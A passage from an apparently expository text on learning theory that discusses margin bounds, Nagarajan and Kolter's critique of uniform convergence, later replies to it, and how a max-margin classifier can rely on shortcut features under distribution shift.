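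‖μ‖ can grow more slowly if the variance is concentrated in fewer directions. If the k-th largest variance is k^(−α), with α between 1/2 and 1, the required growth of ‖μ‖ no longer depends on d. Performance also improves if μ points in a direction of low variance, because the two classes then overlap less. For Gaussian scatter, a matching lower bound shows that the upper bound has the right form in the two main cases.

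The real difference between the classes may account for little of the margin. For example, with n = 100 examples, d = 10,000 features and scatter of variance 1, the widest margin is about √(‖μ‖² + d/n) = √(‖μ‖² + 100). The test error is about the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds ‖μ‖² divided by this margin.

| Length of μ | Widest margin | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50% |
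| 3 | 10.4 | 19% |
| 5 | 11.2 | 1.3% |

The margin is 10 even when the classes are identical, because the classifier can memorise 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions. As the margin increases by 12%, test error falls from 50% to 1.3%. The main term of the fixed-feature bound is still about 1.8 in the last row, so a classifier can do very well even when the bound doesn't guarantee it.

### Can a better bound of the same kind help?

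The fixed-feature bound and most bounds for deep networks rely on uniform convergence, meaning they limit the gap between true risk and training loss for a whole set of classifiers at once. Leaving out classifiers that training would never produce can tighten such a bound. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that in some cases even the smallest useful set gives a vacuous bound.

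Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on different numbers of MNIST images. They updated the weights after every image and stopped when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training images, while the spectral bound by Bartlett and colleagues and the PAC-Bayes bound by Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, with 16 times as many images, test error would fall by about 70% and the bounds would become more than six times larger.

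The bounds grew because the product of the spectral norms of the layers' weights rose about in proportion to n, which more than canceled the division by √n. Batches of one image are unusual, and Nagarajan and Kolter report that the bounds behaved better with larger batches. The growth is therefore a serious defect of these bounds under some training settings, but not necessarily all.

The theoretical example is a linear classifier. Each input has a short true part, which determines the label, and a long noise part with many more Gaussian entries than there are training examples. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step, which adds up the vectors y_i x_i. The table shows how the two parts contribute to the correct class's score if the noise part has 1,000 times as many entries as there are training examples.

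| Example | True part | Noise part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training set | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| From the training set, with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier gets every training example right and misclassifies fewer than one new example in 10,000. But if we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training set, the classifier gets every example wrong.

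The reversed training set is exactly as probable as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound may fail on a small share of possible training sets, but they must be the same training sets for every classifier. If that share is at most a quarter, some training set and its reversed version both remain. The classifier trained on that set has a true risk near zero but misclassifies every example in the reversed version, so the gap is close to 1 and the bound must be too. Limiting the bound to classifiers with low true risk does not help, because every classifier in the argument already has low true risk.

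Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Test error fell as the training set grew to about 65,000 points. But when they moved each training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has small distortions around the training points.

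The paper acknowledges two limits to this result. It applies only to two-sided bounds, which also limit how far the training error can be above the true risk. In the linear example, the large gap comes from training error above the true risk, which is harmless. The result also does not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay or other explicit regularisation.

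### Replies

One reply is to apply uniform convergence to a substitute for the learned classifier. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) splits the gap between true risk and training error into three parts: the gap for the substitute, the difference between the two classifiers' true risks, and the difference between their training errors. In linear regression, the substitute is the predictor that training would have produced from noiseless labels. In an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, the paper constructs the substitute by discarding a few bits of information about the training data. Uniform convergence works for these substitutes, but a separate argument has to show that the learned predictor is not much worse.

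Another reply is to compare only predictors that fit the training set. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) proves, for a linear regression problem, that bounds based on the norm alone cannot show any learning. A uniform bound holds for predictors that have a small norm and fit the data perfectly, and it is tight enough to show that the error of the one with the smallest norm approaches the best possible. This restriction excludes the case used in Nagarajan and Kolter's argument, which pairs a classifier trained on the original data with reversed data that it does not fit.

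*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general bound of this kind for linear regression with Gaussian data. The bound recovers a known result on benign overfitting, in which a predictor fits noisy labels exactly but still performs nearly as well on new data. Both papers concern squared error, so neither directly gives a margin bound for classification.

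*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (Glasgow, Wei and colleagues, 2022) studies classification and shows that one-sided bounds fail too, under the additional assumption that the same set of classifiers must also serve for data with the opposite true direction. It then uses a different kind of argument to prove that the widest-margin classifier does well in the same setting.

The previous example, with ‖μ‖ = 5, explains both results. A classifier that only memorises the noise has a margin of 10, which is 89% of the maximum, and a test error close to 50%. The widest-margin classifier has a margin of 11.2 and a test error of 1.3%. Any bound of the form constant/γ² that is valid for both classifiers must be at least about 0.5 at a margin of 10, and therefore at least about 0.4 at 11.2. No bound that shrinks smoothly in this way can account for the sudden drop in error, which Glasgow and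 colleagues prove for every fixed power of the margin.

A classifier can come that close to the maximum margin without using the true direction, but not much closer. To gain the last part of the margin, it has to combine the memorised noise with the true direction. The memorised part has a large effect on the training examples but hardly any on new ones, because a new example's noise is nearly at right angles to it. Glasgow and colleagues prove that, in this setting, every classifier whose margin is within a small fraction of the maximum has a low test error if the signal is strong enough.

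A similar result provably holds for two-layer networks on a task that no linear classifier can solve, when the activation function is ReLU raised to a power between 1 and 2. For ordinary ReLU, the proof leaves no range in which uniform convergence fails but the widest margin succeeds. If the signal is too weak, some networks with nearly the widest margin do no better than guessing. Gradient descent also might not find a network with a margin this close to the maximum.

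### When test conditions change

These results all assume that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. If the source changes, a wider margin can directly raise test error. The classifier may have gained that margin by relying on a shortcut, a feature that matches the label on most training examples but may not do so elsewhere.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) explains why a widest-margin classifier uses a shortcut even when reliable features are enough to classify every training example. It shows that widest-margin classifiers fitted to random features of MNIST images need longer weight vectors to separate more examples. The few training examples on which the shortcut is wrong therefore need only a short weight vector. The classifier can keep its whole weight vector short by relying on the shortcut for most examples and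 using the reliable features just enough to get the rest right.

Suppose a classifier has to distinguish cows from camels using two numbers. The first measures the animal's shape and is positive for cows and negative for camels. The second measures the background and is 2 for grass and −2 for sand. Most training photographs of cows are taken on grass and lie at (1, 2). A few are taken on sand, show the cow's shape very clearly, and lie at (5, −2). The photographs of camels have the signs reversed, so most lie at (−1, −2) and a few at (−5, 2).

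The vector (1, 0) uses only the shape and classifies everything correctly. The hard-margin SVM solution is v = (1/3, 1/3), which gives the background the same weight as the shape. The table lists geometric margins.

| Photograph | Shape only | Widest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cow on grass | 1 | 2.12 |
| Very clear cow on sand | 5 | 2.12 |
| Ordinary cow on sand, not in the training set | 1 | −0.71 |

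Both classifiers label every training photograph correctly, and the SVM's smallest margin is more than twice that of the shape-only classifier. When cows and camels are equally likely to stand on grass or sand, the SVM misclassifies half of all ordinary photographs, while the shape-only classifier still labels them all correctly.

The outcome depends on how the features are scaled and which examples are in the training set. If the background feature were 0.2 or −0.2 instead of 2 or −2, the SVM would still give it some weight, but too little to cause any of these mistakes. Adding one ordinary cow on sand would make the SVM ignore the background completely and lower the widest possible margin from 2.12 to 1.
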